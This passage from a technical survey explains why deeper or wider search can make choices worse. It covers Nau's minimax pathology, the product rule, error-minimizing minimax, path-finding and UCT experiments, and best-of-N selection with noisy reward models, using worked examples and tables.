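In the theorem, $c$ is the lowest chance, over all positions, that the evaluator gives a position the highest possible score. Suppose that knowing the scores of other positions at the same depth never cuts this chance by more than a factor of $p$. If $c/p$ is above a threshold that depends on the number of moves per position, the chance that all moves tie approaches 1 as the depth grows. The threshold is 0.382 for two moves per position, 0.165 for ten and 0.056 for fifty, and it approaches zero as the number of moves grows. Any evaluator with a positive $c/p$ will therefore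 cause pathology if there are enough moves per position.

An example with two moves per position shows why. Suppose each position at the end of the search has an independent 50% chance of the top score, which is good for the player who moves last. That player has at least one move to a top-scoring position with probability $1-0.5^2=0.75$. The opponent, who moves just before, can't prevent this if both available moves allow it, which has probability $0.75^2$, or about 0.56. Repeating these two steps four more times gives 0.65, 0.77, 0.90 and 0.98. Deeper search therefore becomes more likely to return the top score, regardless of the positions' true values.

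Nau also found pathology in the P-game, a board-splitting game that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had invented for a different purpose, to study the efficiency of search methods. Each square of the board contains a 1 or a 0 at random. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away, the second player does the same horizontally, and they continue until one square is left. If it contains a 1, the player who made the last move wins. Nau set the chance of a 1 at 0.382, because in long games almost any other value makes one of the players nearly certain to win.

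The obvious evaluator counts the 1s that are left. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) calculates how often a program using this evaluator would find the winning move when one of its two moves wins and the other loses. With ten moves left in the game, a program that looks one move ahead is right 67.5% of the time, and one that looks eight moves ahead is right 58.1% of the time. A program that looks nine moves ahead is right every time, because the count always predicts the winner correctly when only one move remains.

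The evaluator in the P-game becomes more accurate near the end of the game. A program that chooses using only the counts after its own move is right 59% of the time with fifteen moves left and 95% of the time with three left. A deeper search therefore uses much more accurate scores, but its choices still get worse. This result answers some readers who had suggested that deeper search works in chess because evaluators become more accurate near the end of the game.

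The effect of deeper search here also depends on the number of moves per position, as the general theorem suggests. In simulations of 3,200 P-games with seven moves left, searching to depth five instead of depth one raised the program's accuracy from 76% to 81% when each position had two moves, but lowered it from 59% to 54% when each had five.

Nau reports Pearl's 1983 finding that, for a certain class of games and a wide class of evaluators, the evaluator's error must fall by more than 50% at each successive level to prevent the effect. This is stricter than in the worked example, where halving the error every two levels was enough. The P-game evaluator improves far more slowly, at least early on. Its error, measured by wrong choices at depth one, falls by only 8% between ten and nine moves from the end. Pearl also found that the pathology disappears if some lines of play end early at random.

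*The multi-player version of minimax displays game-tree pathology* (Mutchler, 1991) extended Nau's theorem to games with more than two players. The search method is max^n, in which each player picks the move with the highest backed-up score for that player. Pathology therefore doesn't require two players with exactly opposed interests.

In the 1980 summary, Nau wrote that pathology doesn't appear to occur in chess or checkers, and he did not conclude that chess programs should search less. He believed that most game trees have an underlying tendency towards pathology, which other factors usually override.

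### Changing the back-up rule

The earlier theorem about posterior means implies that extra scores can't make the choice worse on average if a program keeps all its scores and combines them by Bayes' rule. These results don't contradict it, because minimax discards the scores of the shallower positions and treats the deepest ones as exact. This suggests that the fault lies in how minimax uses the scores, and several researchers have tried to replace it.

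Pearl suggested that the evaluator should estimate the probability that a position is a forced win, and that the program should combine these estimates as probabilities. After a player makes a move, the position is a win for that player only if every reply by the opponent fails. If the replies are independent,

$$p(g) = \prod_{g'} \big(1-p(g')\big)$$

where $p(g)$ is the probability that position $g$ is a win for the player who moved there, and the product covers every position $g'$ that the opponent can reach from $g$. This is the product rule.

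Suppose a player must choose between two moves, and the opponent has two replies to each. After the first move, each reply has a 60% chance of winning for the opponent. After the second, one reply has a 70% chance and the other a 10% chance. Minimax uses only the opponent's best reply, so it values the first move at 0.4 and the second at 0.3 and plays the first. The product rule gives the first move $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$ and the second $0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$, so it plays the second. If the probabilities are right and independent, the product rule is correct. The first move gives the opponent two good chances of a winning reply, and minimax counts only one of them.

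The P-game suits this rule well. The two halves of a board share no squares, so their values are independent. The counts for the two halves add up to the count for the whole board, so a deeper search loses none of the information in a shallower one. Nau tested the rule using the fraction of favourable squares as a rough estimate of the probability of winning. The table shows how often each rule found the winning move with ten moves left.

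| Search depth | Minimax | Product rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.670 |
| 2 | 0.666 | 0.669 |
| 4 | 0.658 | 0.676 |
| 6 | 0.650 | 0.684 |
| 8 | 0.581 | 0.747 |

The two rules are identical at depth one, so the difference in the first row is only sampling noise. At greater depths, the product rule gets better as depth increases and minimax gets worse. Nau also tried a variant called the N-game, which uses the same moves but sets up the board so that neighbouring positions tend to have similar values. Minimax isn't pathological in the N-game, and the two rules did about equally well.

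The product rule made better choices but won surprisingly few extra games. Nau played the two rules against each other in 3,200 P-games at each search depth, and the product rule won 54.0% of the games at depth six but only 47.8% at depth three. He suggested that one better decision is rarely enough, because a player's own later mistakes can cancel the opponent's. At depth six, the rules differ only in the first few moves of a ten-move game, after which both programs can search far enough to play perfectly. When Nau put the accuracy figures for those first moves into a simple model of the game, he got a predicted win rate of 53.9% for the product rule, close to the actual 54.0%.

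Another proposal was to change the evaluator. Abramson (1985), in *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology*, designed one that looks for certain patterns that guarantee a win, and found no pathology when he tested it.

### Error-minimizing minimax

A later method keeps the win-or-loss labels of minimax but also tracks how likely each label is to be wrong. Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009), in *Error Minimizing Minimax*, start from positions with two moves and an evaluator that is wrong with probability $e$, independently for each position. Searching one level deeper gives a wrong label with the following probability:

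- $e^2$ if both moves win, because the program has to be wrong about both;
- $e(1-e)$ if one move wins, because it has to miss the win and see the other move correctly;
- $1-(1-e)^2$ if both moves lose, because one mistake is enough.

With an error of 10%, these come to 1%, 9% and 19%. Searching deeper therefore increases the error only in positions where every move loses. The trees in the worked example have no positions where both moves win, the case where search helps most. But any game that both players can win must contain some positions where every move loses. Wilson and colleagues conclude that even games like chess should have parts, which they call local pathologies, where a deeper search is less reliable.

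Their method, error-minimizing minimax, tries to stop the search from using those parts. At each position it does the following:

1. It scores the position directly and records the label and the evaluator's error rate. At the depth limit, it returns these.
2. Otherwise it searches each move in the same way, one level less deep.
3. If every move seems to lose, it calls the position lost. The error is the chance that at least one of those labels is wrong.
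4. If some move seems to win, it calls the position won. The error is the chance that all the apparent wins are wrong and all the apparent losses are right.
5. If the error is above 50%, it reverses the label and subtracts the error from 100%.
6. It compares this result with the direct score from step 1 and returns whichever has the lower error.

In the paper's example, the evaluator has an error of 10%, the first player has two moves, and the search looks two levels ahead. After one move, both of the opponent's replies seem to lose. The label from the search has an error of 19%, so the method keeps the direct score, which gives the same label with an error of 10%. After the other move, one of the opponent's replies seems to win. The label from the search has an error of 9%, so the method uses it instead of the direct score. The method then labels the first player's position as won, with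 an error of $0.10 \times 0.91$, or 9.1%. Without step 6, the error would have been $0.19 \times 0.91$, or 17.29%, as in the worked example after two levels.

Wilson and colleagues tested error-minimizing minimax on 10,000 P-games, first with an artificial evaluator that gives the wrong label at random 10% of the time. Minimax and the product rule got worse with depth, but error-minimizing minimax did not. With the natural evaluator, based on the share of winning squares, the product rule did slightly better than error-minimizing minimax, and both beat minimax.

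Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, ran further tests with an artificial evaluator that is wrong 20% of the time. In P-games of eleven moves, error-minimizing minimax made over 20% more correct choices than minimax at depth seven, but its accuracy dropped slightly between depths seven and nine. The drop disappeared when the researchers gave the program the position's true type, which it normally has to estimate from its own labels.

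They also mixed the two games by starting from an N-game and replacing a share of its squares at random. With the artificial evaluator and a search depth of five, the new method outperformed minimax in every mixture, and by 26% in pure P-games. With the natural evaluator, it outperformed minimax only when about half or more of the squares were replaced.

The last test used Kalah, a game in which players move seeds around a board and try to capture the most. The researchers simplified the rules, for example by fixing the number of moves and leaving out extra turns. Error-minimizing minimax won more often than minimax at every depth tested, with 10,000 games played at each. This is better evidence than the board-splitting games because the evaluator came from earlier work on playing Kalah well. However, the researchers chose the method's 20% error rate by trial and error, which gave it some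 tuning that minimax didn't have.

### What the new rules have to know

Both methods need more than a score. The product rule needs the probability that a position is won, and it can't correct for an overconfident evaluator. The artificial evaluator is an extreme case. If the program uses that evaluator's labels as probabilities of one and zero, the product rule gives the same answers as minimax, because a product of ones and zeros equals their minimum.

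Error-minimizing minimax requires the probability that each label is wrong, but it uses the evaluator's overall error rate instead. Suppose 90% of positions are won and the evaluator mislabels 10% of the won positions and 10% of the lost ones. Out of 100 positions, it labels 9 of the 90 won positions and 9 of the 10 lost positions as lost. Half of its "lost" labels are therefore wrong, even though its overall error rate is only 10%. As with shrinkage, a correct calculation requires a prior, which here is the proportion of positions that are won.

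Measuring even the overall error rate requires true values. Wilson and colleagues got them by solving many small P-games completely, then counted the evaluator's mistakes. Large games can't be solved this way, and Zuckerman and colleagues used a rough estimate instead. If 12 of 16 remaining squares favour one player, their program counts the position as won for that player and estimates the error at 4 in 16, or 25%. They acknowledge that this may not be the best approach.

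Both methods also assume that errors on different positions are independent. A real evaluator that misjudges a position is likely to misjudge the positions that follow from it. Several replies that all seem to lose are then weaker evidence than the formulas imply, because a single flaw in the evaluator could explain all of those scores.

Both new rules are also slower than minimax because they can't use alpha-beta pruning, which skips positions that can't affect the minimax value. The new rules need the probabilities or errors of those positions. Chess programs have long used pruning, and according to Abramson's survey *Control Strategies for Two-Player Games* (1989), it can double the search depth in the best case. The experiments compared programs at equal depth, so they don't show which would win with equal computing time. Zuckerman and colleagues accept that their method would be at a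 serious disadvantage in a game without pathological positions, where minimax could use the time it saves to search deeper.

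## The view that real problems mostly escape the pathology

Few of the games that people play seem to be pathological. Zuckerman and colleagues accept that in popular games such as chess and checkers, programs that searched deeper have almost always played better. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, name deeper minimax search, made possible by faster hardware, as a key reason for the chess computer Deep Blue's success.

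Chess programs have imperfect evaluators, so at least one of Nau's other assumptions must fail in chess. His critics have concentrated on his assumptions that neighbouring positions can have completely different true values and that the evaluator is equally likely to mislabel a position at any depth.

### Neighbouring positions are alike

A chess player who is a queen ahead will still be winning after most reasonable moves. In *Lookahead Pathology in Real-Time Path-Finding*, Luštrek and Bulitko describe this dependence between nearby positions as the most common explanation for why real games don't show the pathology, and cite Ivan Bratko and Matjaž Gams (1982) among the sources for it.

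A small change to the earlier two-move example shows how it works. In that example, every won position had one winning move and one losing move. Suppose instead that both moves win in a fraction $q$ of the won positions. Don Beal studied trees of this general kind after finding the pathology. The program will call such a position lost only if it gets both moves wrong, so the two error rates become

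$$a' = (1-q)\,b(1-a) + q\,b^2 \qquad b' = 1-(1-a)^2$$

Small errors are multiplied by about $2(1-q)$ every two levels, instead of by 2, so they shrink if both moves win in more than half of the won positions. The table shows how often the program, using an evaluator that is wrong 10% of the time, chooses correctly when one move wins and the other loses.

| Further levels | $q=0$ | $q=0.5$ | $q=0.75$ |
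| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

All three columns use the same evaluator. Deeper search helps in the last column because most won positions offer two ways to win, so the program makes a mistake only if it misses both.

Anton Scheucher and Hermann Kaindl (1998) built similarity into their trees differently. They gave each move a value and added up the values along the path to a position. Siblings, the positions one move below the same parent, share every move except the last, so their totals are close. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan, models like this showed that correlation between siblings is enough to remove the pathology from minimax. Scheucher and Kaindl's evaluator also used many scores instead of just "won" and "lost", and its error fell sharply with depth.

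Neighbouring positions can share errors too. Zuckerman and colleagues describe a study by Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko of the king and rook against king endgame in chess. Deeper search could make the backed-up scores less accurate and still improve the choice of move, because the evaluator was biased by a similar amount on all the positions at the edge of the search, which kept them in the same order. Beal's original result therefore doesn't by itself imply worse play.

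### Clear wins are easier to recognize

Mitja Luštrek, Bratko and Gams found a way to remove the pathology without any similarity between neighbours. Luštrek's *Pathology in heuristic search* summarizes their model, which follows Beal's except that true values are real numbers and the evaluator adds Gaussian noise. An earlier version, in Luštrek's *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model* (2004), also usually showed no pathology.

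The noise has the same spread at every depth, but it can cause the evaluator to mislabel a smaller share of positions at greater depths. Suppose that positions worth more than zero are won, those worth less are lost, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator will put a position worth 0.5 on the wrong side of zero about 31% of the time, but a position worth 3 only about 0.1% of the time. If each move changes the value by a limited amount, a game that starts out even will still be nearly even after one move. Many moves later, some positions will be clearly won or clearly lost, so a deeper search reaches more positions that are easy to label.

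Luštrek argues that the fixed error rate in Beal's and Nau's models is unrealistic, and that correcting it is enough to counter the growth of errors under minimax.

The improvement must be faster than in Nau's board-splitting game, though. Whether a real game avoids the pathology therefore depends on how quickly its positions become clear, which a programmer has to measure.

### Why a maximum can be more accurate than the scores behind it

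The real-valued model also gives an answer to Nau's original question of why minimax works. If a player has two moves and one leads to a better position, the player should choose that move, so the parent's true value is the true value of the better position. Minimax gives the parent the higher of the two positions' scores.

If the evaluator overrates the better of two child positions, the parent's score is too high, and the worse position's score can only raise it further. If the evaluator underrates the better position, the worse position's score may exceed it and bring the parent's score back up towards the true value. Luštrek argues that the worse position's score is usually low, so it reduces the parent's error more often than it increases it.

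With independent bell-curve errors of standard deviation 1, and true values a distance $\delta$ apart, the mean squared error of the maximum is

$$1 + \delta^2\,\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{\delta}{\sqrt2}\right) - \sqrt2\,\delta\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{\delta}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of a point. A single score has a mean squared error of 1. For any positive $\delta$, the last term is larger than the one before it, because $\Phi(-x)$ is always less than $\varphi(x)/x$. The maximum is therefore more accurate than either score unless the two positions are equally good. The table gives some values.

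| Distance between true values | Average error of the maximum | Standard deviation of its error | Root-mean-square error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3.0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The second column shows the optimizer's curse again, since the maximum is too high on average. The minimum is too low by the same amounts, so the biases tend to cancel over two levels of a game. But the spread of the error falls at both levels.

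The gain is small and can disappear when there are many moves. With ten equally good moves, the maximum is too high by 1.54 on average, with a root-mean-square error of 1.65. Its standard deviation is only 0.59, though, so the choice may still improve if the evaluator overrates every option by about the same amount.

### Three factors

In 2010 the two sides published a joint study, *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, including Bratko and Gams, 2010). They ran simulations on several kinds of synthetic tree and then experimented with real games. They measured pathology by dividing the share of correct choices at one depth by the share one level deeper. A ratio above 1 means that the deeper search chose correctly less often.

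Three factors had the most influence:

- the branching factor, which is the number of moves per position;
- local similarity, which is how closely the true values of nearby positions agree;
- granularity, which is the number of distinct scores the evaluator can give.

Pathology was more likely and more severe when there were many moves, low similarity and few distinct scores. Kaluža, Luštrek and colleagues had already examined these factors together in *Pathology in Minimax Searching* (2007).

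The factors interact because minimax discards scores. Taking the maximum removes low scores and taking the minimum removes high ones, so fewer distinct values remain after each level. Luštrek's doctoral thesis, *Patologija v hevrističnih preiskovalnih algoritmih* (2007), shows that an evaluator with too few possible scores soon behaves like one that can only give "won" or "lost". This happens faster with more moves per position, because with ten moves, each level discards nine of every ten scores. Similarity between neighbouring positions slows it down. A game with more moves per position therefore needs a more finely graded evaluator to escape the pathology.

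Nau and colleagues showed that two other proposed causes are special cases of local similarity. Nau had found that a pathological game could become normal if players could reach the same position by several routes, and Bratko and Gams had noted that it helps to have enough reliably scored positions in the tree.

Zuckerman and colleagues report results for the real games, which were two chess endgames, kalah with modified rules, and the 8-puzzle, in which one player slides eight numbered tiles around a square frame. In the chess endgames, between 5.5% and 9.2% of positions were pathological, but deeper search was better overall. In the 8-puzzle, 19.7% of positions were pathological. Kalah was the first real game to show pathology consistently throughout the game, provided that each position had enough moves.

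The chess figures fit the view that real games mostly escape the pathology. An evaluator with random errors will sometimes, by chance, choose well at one depth and badly at the next, so some positions would look pathological in any game. Kalah is a stronger exception because the pathology lasted throughout the game, although the researchers had changed the rules to make the experiments easier.

### Path-finding without an opponent

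The pathology also occurs without an opponent. Vadim Bulitko and colleagues found it in 2003 in a small synthetic tree with one decision maker. *Pathology in Single Agent Search* (2005) gives an example in which looking two levels ahead instead of one raises the error from 0.461 to 0.486, even though the evaluator never overestimates the remaining cost. Bulitko also found the effect in the 8-puzzle with a neural network as the evaluator.

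The largest single-agent study used maps from a commercial role-playing game. Luštrek and Bulitko, in *Thinking Too Much*, set 1,000 path-finding problems on five maps, each with a shortest path between 90 and 100 units long. For each problem, they varied the search depth from one to ten moves. Their program repeats four steps:

1. It looks at every square within $d$ moves, where $d$ is the search depth.
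2. It scores the squares at the edge of this area by their distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles, and picks the one with the lowest estimated total cost.
3. If that cost is higher than the estimate stored for the current square, it raises the stored estimate.
4. It walks to the chosen square before searching again.

The third step lets the program learn its way out of dead ends.

In 92.8% of the problems, the path became longer at least once when the depth rose by one. This is a loose test of pathology, because each problem gives nine chances for an increase, and one small increase is enough even if the path gets much shorter overall. In an earlier experiment on a different set of problems, Luštrek and Bulitko counted only increases of more than 9% in the rate of wrong moves. The share of pathological problems fell only from 61.5% to 57.7%, so small fluctuations don't explain most of those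 cases.

The maps themselves weren't the main cause of the pathology. When Luštrek and Bulitko tested the squares one by one, only 3.9% were pathological, meaning that one search depth gave a best move and the next didn't. They then changed parts of the experiment to find the cause. The table shows how many problems had at least one increase in the rate of wrong moves.

| Version of the experiment | Pathological problems |
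| --- | --- |
| Ordinary program | 93.7% |
| Errors measured without the learned estimates | 70.4% |
| New search after every move | 34.7% |
| Same squares at every depth, no learning | 23.2% |
| Random squares, same at every depth, no learning | 16.9% |

Two features of the program account for much of the effect. At depth one, the program searches after every step, whereas at depth ten it commits to ten steps before searching again. A shallow program also returns to the same squares more often, so it benefits more from what it has learned. Both features help shallow searches catch up, and neither involves errors that grow as the program backs up its scores, so most of this evidence doesn't support Nau's explanation. It does show that increasing the search depth of a real program may produce worse paths.

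Searching after every move produced paths that were 1.5 to 2.6 times shorter at depths above one, but at depth ten the program examined 10.8 times as many squares per move.

Luštrek and Bulitko suggest a further cause, a version of the optimizer's curse. The program looks for a low estimated distance, and its estimates are never too high. The lowest estimate is therefore likely to be much too low, and a deeper search has more such underestimates to choose from. To test this, they replaced each estimate with one that was too high by the same amount. The share of problems with an increase in wrong moves fell from 93.7% to 86.1%, and the paths were 3.8 to 7.2 times shorter.

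The test was inconclusive. Severe cases, in which the path got longer at four or more of the nine steps, rose from 18% to about 55% of the problems. The pessimistic estimates also used the true distances, which a real program wouldn't know.

### Monte Carlo tree search and its averaging rule

Minimax is no longer the only important search method for games. Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo combined with neural networks, grows its tree one position at a time and backs up averages. In its most common form, called UCT, the program starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

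$$\bar Q(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_a}}$$

Here $\bar Q(a)$ is the average of the scores found so far below that move, $n$ is the number of visits to the position and $n_a$ is the number of visits to the move. The second term favours moves that the program has rarely tried, and the exploration constant $c$ sets its weight. When the program reaches a new position, it scores that position and updates the average for every move that led there. On the opponent's turns, it uses the scores from the opponent's point of view.

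Averaging works even against an opponent who doesn't choose replies at random, because the visits concentrate on the strongest replies. Suppose a move allows two replies, which leave the player with scores of 0.2 and 0.8. The plain average is 0.5, but if 90% of the visits go to the first reply, the average is 0.26, close to the minimax value of 0.2. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved in 2006 that UCT finds the best move in the limit. A year later, Coquelin and Munos showed that in the worst case this can take an extremely long time.

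Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether UCT can get worse on the way to that limit. They designed "critical win-loss games", in which every position is a win for one of the players. If the player to move is losing, every move loses. If the player to move is winning, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others loses with probability $\gamma$, the critical rate. No move is a mistake when $\gamma$ is 0, but when $\gamma$ is 1 only one move in each won position is correct, so the game trees are of the kind in Nau's theorem.

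They proved that at a critical rate of 1, with a budget of $N$ positions, UCT is pathological whenever

$$c \ge \sqrt{\frac{N^3}{2\ln N}}$$

even if the evaluator gives the true value of every position. With so large a constant, the second term outweighs any difference between the averages, so the program ignores its scores and fills the tree level by level. It then averages over good and bad replies alike.

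For two moves per position, the table gives the share of positions that are won for the first player after the right move and after the wrong one.

| Levels below the move | After the right move | After the wrong move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 65.6% |

The difference halves at every level. After ten more levels, there are 2,047 positions below each move, counting the one immediately after it, and the right move leads by only 11 wins, or about half a percentage point. If the program then stops partway through a level, chance differences in the positions it has reached can easily outweigh this lead. Minimax with the same perfect evaluator would choose correctly at every depth, so the errors come entirely from the averaging.

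The theorem has little direct bearing on practice because it needs a very large constant $c$. For a budget of 10,000 positions, $c$ must be at least 233,000, whereas the value from standard theory is about 1.4. In their experiments, however, Nguyen and Ramanujan often found pathology at much lower values of $c$.

These experiments used games 50 moves deep and an imperfect evaluator. To make its errors realistic, the evaluator used scores that the chess program Stockfish gives without looking ahead. These scores were sorted into two sets by whether a deep search judged the position won or lost, and the evaluator drew from the set that matched the position it was scoring. For each combination of settings, UCT searched 500 generated games with budgets from 10 to 100,000 iterations, and its accuracy at each budget was compared with its accuracy at the smallest.

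At a critical rate of 1, UCT got worse with more search for every exploration constant, number of moves and version of the evaluator tested. At 0.9, the effect was clearest with many moves and a large exploration constant. At 0.5, it almost disappeared. Minimax was also pathological in these games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

A high critical rate means low similarity between neighbours, so these results mostly agree with those of Nau and colleagues. The exception is that pathology appeared even though the evaluator gave many distinct scores. Nguyen and Ramanujan conclude that both the number of scores and how researchers model the evaluator may matter.

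Luštrek's argument suggests a reason. In his model, a high score is evidence that a position is clearly won, and clearly won positions are easier to label. In the critical win-loss games, a position is either won or lost, with no degrees between, and the evaluator draws its score at random from the set for that outcome. The fine grading therefore doesn't track real differences in how safe a win is, and the evaluator doesn't become more accurate at greater depth. Luštrek had criticized the older models for the same assumptions.

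UCT also showed little or no pathology in the board-splitting games that had been highly pathological for minimax. Nguyen and Ramanujan could test only small versions of these games, because the program had to keep the whole tree in memory.

One study tested whether real games have high critical rates by examining about 20,000 chess positions for each of several sampling methods. It used deep Stockfish searches in place of true values and counted how many moves changed the winner. About 40% to 50% of the positions had a critical rate above 0.9. Later in the game, most positions had a rate either below 0.1 or above 0.9, so chess may contain large regions with low rates and large regions with high ones.

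This measurement probably overstates the danger. It leaves out draws and records only which side Stockfish favours, so in a nearly equal position, a move that shifts the score from slightly positive to slightly negative counts as losing a won game. Chess programs also benefit from deeper search despite these critical positions, perhaps because their evaluators identify clear wins.

Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether UCT becomes pathological in any real domain and whether a different rule for choosing which moves to explore would prevent it. They recommend that anyone using UCT first plot its performance against the search budget.

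## Which kinds of error make more search harmful

Errors can also spoil a single choice, with no tree or opponent involved. In an earlier example, one option was scored exactly and several worthless ones were scored noisily, and the search got worse as it widened. In other examples, widening the search helped. Whether a wider search helps depends on how often very large errors occur and on whether good and bad options have the same kind of error.

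Suppose a program picks the candidate with the highest raw score, without shrinkage, from $n$ candidates. A share $p$ of them are good and worth $D$, and the rest are bad and worth 0. A random pick is good with probability $p$, so a search is useless if its pick is only as likely to be good, and harmful if its pick is less likely to be.

### Errors of the same kind

If the errors are independent and identically distributed, good and bad candidates draw their errors from the same distribution. The pick is then never worse than a random one, and the proof only requires swapping two errors.

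Suppose a good candidate has error $x$, a bad one has error $y$, and the bad one wins. Its score, $y$, is then higher than the good candidate's score, $x+D$, and every other score. If we swap these two errors and hold all the others fixed, the good candidate wins, because it now scores $y+D$, while the bad one scores only $x$ and the other scores are still below $y$.

The swapped arrangement is as likely as the original, so every case in which the bad candidate wins has an equally likely counterpart in which the good one wins. The good candidate therefore wins at least as often as the bad one. This is true of every such pair, so each good candidate wins with probability at least $1/n$. Together, the $pn$ good candidates win with probability at least $p$.

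The proof holds even if the errors are enormous and don't average zero. It also holds for more than two levels of quality, because a more valuable candidate never has a lower chance of winning. However, it doesn't rule out a search of width 1,000 doing worse than one of width 20, as long as both beat a random pick.

### Why the tail of the errors matters

As $n$ grows, the winning score rises, provided the errors have no upper limit. The result of a very wide search therefore depends on what a very high score says about a candidate. If $f$ is the probability density of the errors, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a candidate with score $t$ is good:

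$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{f(t-D)}{f(t)}$$

A good candidate needs an error of $t-D$ to reach this score, while a bad one needs an error of $t$. The second fraction measures how much more common the smaller error is. For three standard types of error, it is

$$\text{normal: } e^{(2tD-D^2)/2\sigma^2} \qquad \text{Laplace: } e^{D/b} \qquad \text{power law: } \left(\frac{t}{t-D}\right)^{\nu+1}$$

With normal errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the fraction grows without limit as the score rises, so the pick becomes almost surely good.

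Laplace errors have a density proportional to $e^{-|e|/b}$, where $e$ is the error and $b$ is the scale. For these errors, the fraction is the same for every score above $D$, so the chance of a good pick levels off. If $p$ is 10% and $D$ and $b$ are both 1, the odds of a good pick level off at $2.72/9$, or 0.30, a chance of about 23%.

With power-law errors, the density of large errors falls in proportion to $e^{-(\nu+1)}$, where $e$ is the error. The fraction approaches 1, so an extremely high score is almost no evidence that a pick is good, and the chance of a good pick returns to $p$.

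The table gives the chance that a candidate with a given score is good, again with $p$ at 10% and $D$ at 1. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1. The power-law errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, so $\nu$ is 3.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Power-law errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 33% | 23% | 25% |
| 4 | 79% | 23% | 22% |
| 6 | 96% | 23% | 18% |
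| 10 | 99.9% | 23% | 14% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 23% | 10.4% |

With the power-law errors, the best of a thousand candidates typically scores about 10 and the best of a million about 100. A search over a million candidates is therefore barely better than a random pick. With normal errors, the best of a million scores only about 5.3, but that is enough for a 93% chance.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves the same three-way split for any true values within a limited range. The paper studies best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers, a reward model (a network trained to rate answers) scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one.

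They also show when each extra candidate is safe. An extra candidate changes the pick only if it scores higher than the current winner, so it can't lower the chance of a good pick if a higher score is always at least as strong evidence of a good candidate as a lower one. This condition holds for all values of $p$ and $D$ exactly when the error density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. Normal and Laplace densities are log-concave, but power-law densities aren't, which is why the last column of the table falls.

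The fall can be too slow to notice. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, power-law errors with $\nu$ between 2.5 and 6 led to clear declines by width 512. With $\nu$ at 30 there was no decline, although in theory one must come eventually.

Rare flaws in an evaluator are also hard to see in small tests. If an evaluator goes wrong only among the top share $\delta$ of scores, the flaw changes the chance of a good pick from $n$ candidates by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$. For a flaw confined to the top hundred-thousandth of scores, this limit is 0.1 percentage points with 100 candidates and 63 points with 100,000. A test on a few hundred candidates therefore can't show that a much wider search is safe.

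### When bad candidates have noisier scores

The swapping proof fails if good and bad candidates have different error distributions, because an error of 3 might then be common for a bad candidate and very rare for a good one. If both have normal errors, with standard deviations $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_b$, the odds that a candidate with score $t$ is good are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\sigma_b}{\sigma_g}\times\exp\left(\frac{t^2}{2\sigma_b^2}-\frac{(t-D)^2}{2\sigma_g^2}\right)$$

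When $\sigma_b$ is larger than $\sigma_g$, the negative term eventually outweighs the positive one and the odds fall to zero, no matter how large $D$ is or how small the difference in noise. This may take an enormous number of candidates.

The following calculation is original to this report. Good candidates make up 10% of the total, and their scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 90% are bad, and their scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

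| Search width | Expected best good score | Expected best bad score | Chance that the pick is good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 75% |
| 100 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 3.25 | 3.21 | 57% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.2 | 4.8 | under 1% |

At width one million, a random pick would be more than ten times as likely to be good as the candidate the search selects. Yet this evaluator would look excellent in an ordinary test, since it ranks a good candidate above a bad one 96% of the time.

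The highest of $m$ normal scores is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above their mean. As $m$ grows, the highest bad score therefore rises about twice as fast as the highest good score and eventually closes the two-point gap.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study the same race. They estimate that the best bad score catches up at a width of about

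$$\exp\left(\frac{D^2}{2(\sigma_b-\sigma_g)^2}\right)$$

which is about 2,981 in the example. This is only a rough estimate of the crossover, and Yano and colleagues warn that it isn't the exact best width. In the example, the best width is far smaller, since the chance of a good pick has already dropped to 57% at a width of 1,000.

They also point out that going from one candidate to two helps if a good candidate usually outscores a bad one, while the result of a very wide search depends on which group's scores have the heavier upper tail. An evaluator that gives good candidates lower scores on average, but with a wider spread, would therefore make results worse at first and then better as the search widens.

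Yano and colleagues often found the harmful combination in real data. They had reward models score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. In about 71% of the cases they report, correct answers had the higher average score and wrong answers the larger spread. A wide search would not necessarily fail in all of these cases, because the extra spread could come from wrong answers with very low scores, which are never selected, or the crossover could lie far beyond any practical search width.

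Gui and colleagues extend the result to many levels of quality. If errors are normal and their standard deviation depends on the true value, a very wide search selects candidates from the noisiest level. In their simulations where the worst candidates had the most noise, performance had clearly declined by width 512 in four of six settings, and in the worst setting the pick was worse than random. In one of those four, the evaluator ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

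### Theorems about Goodhart's law

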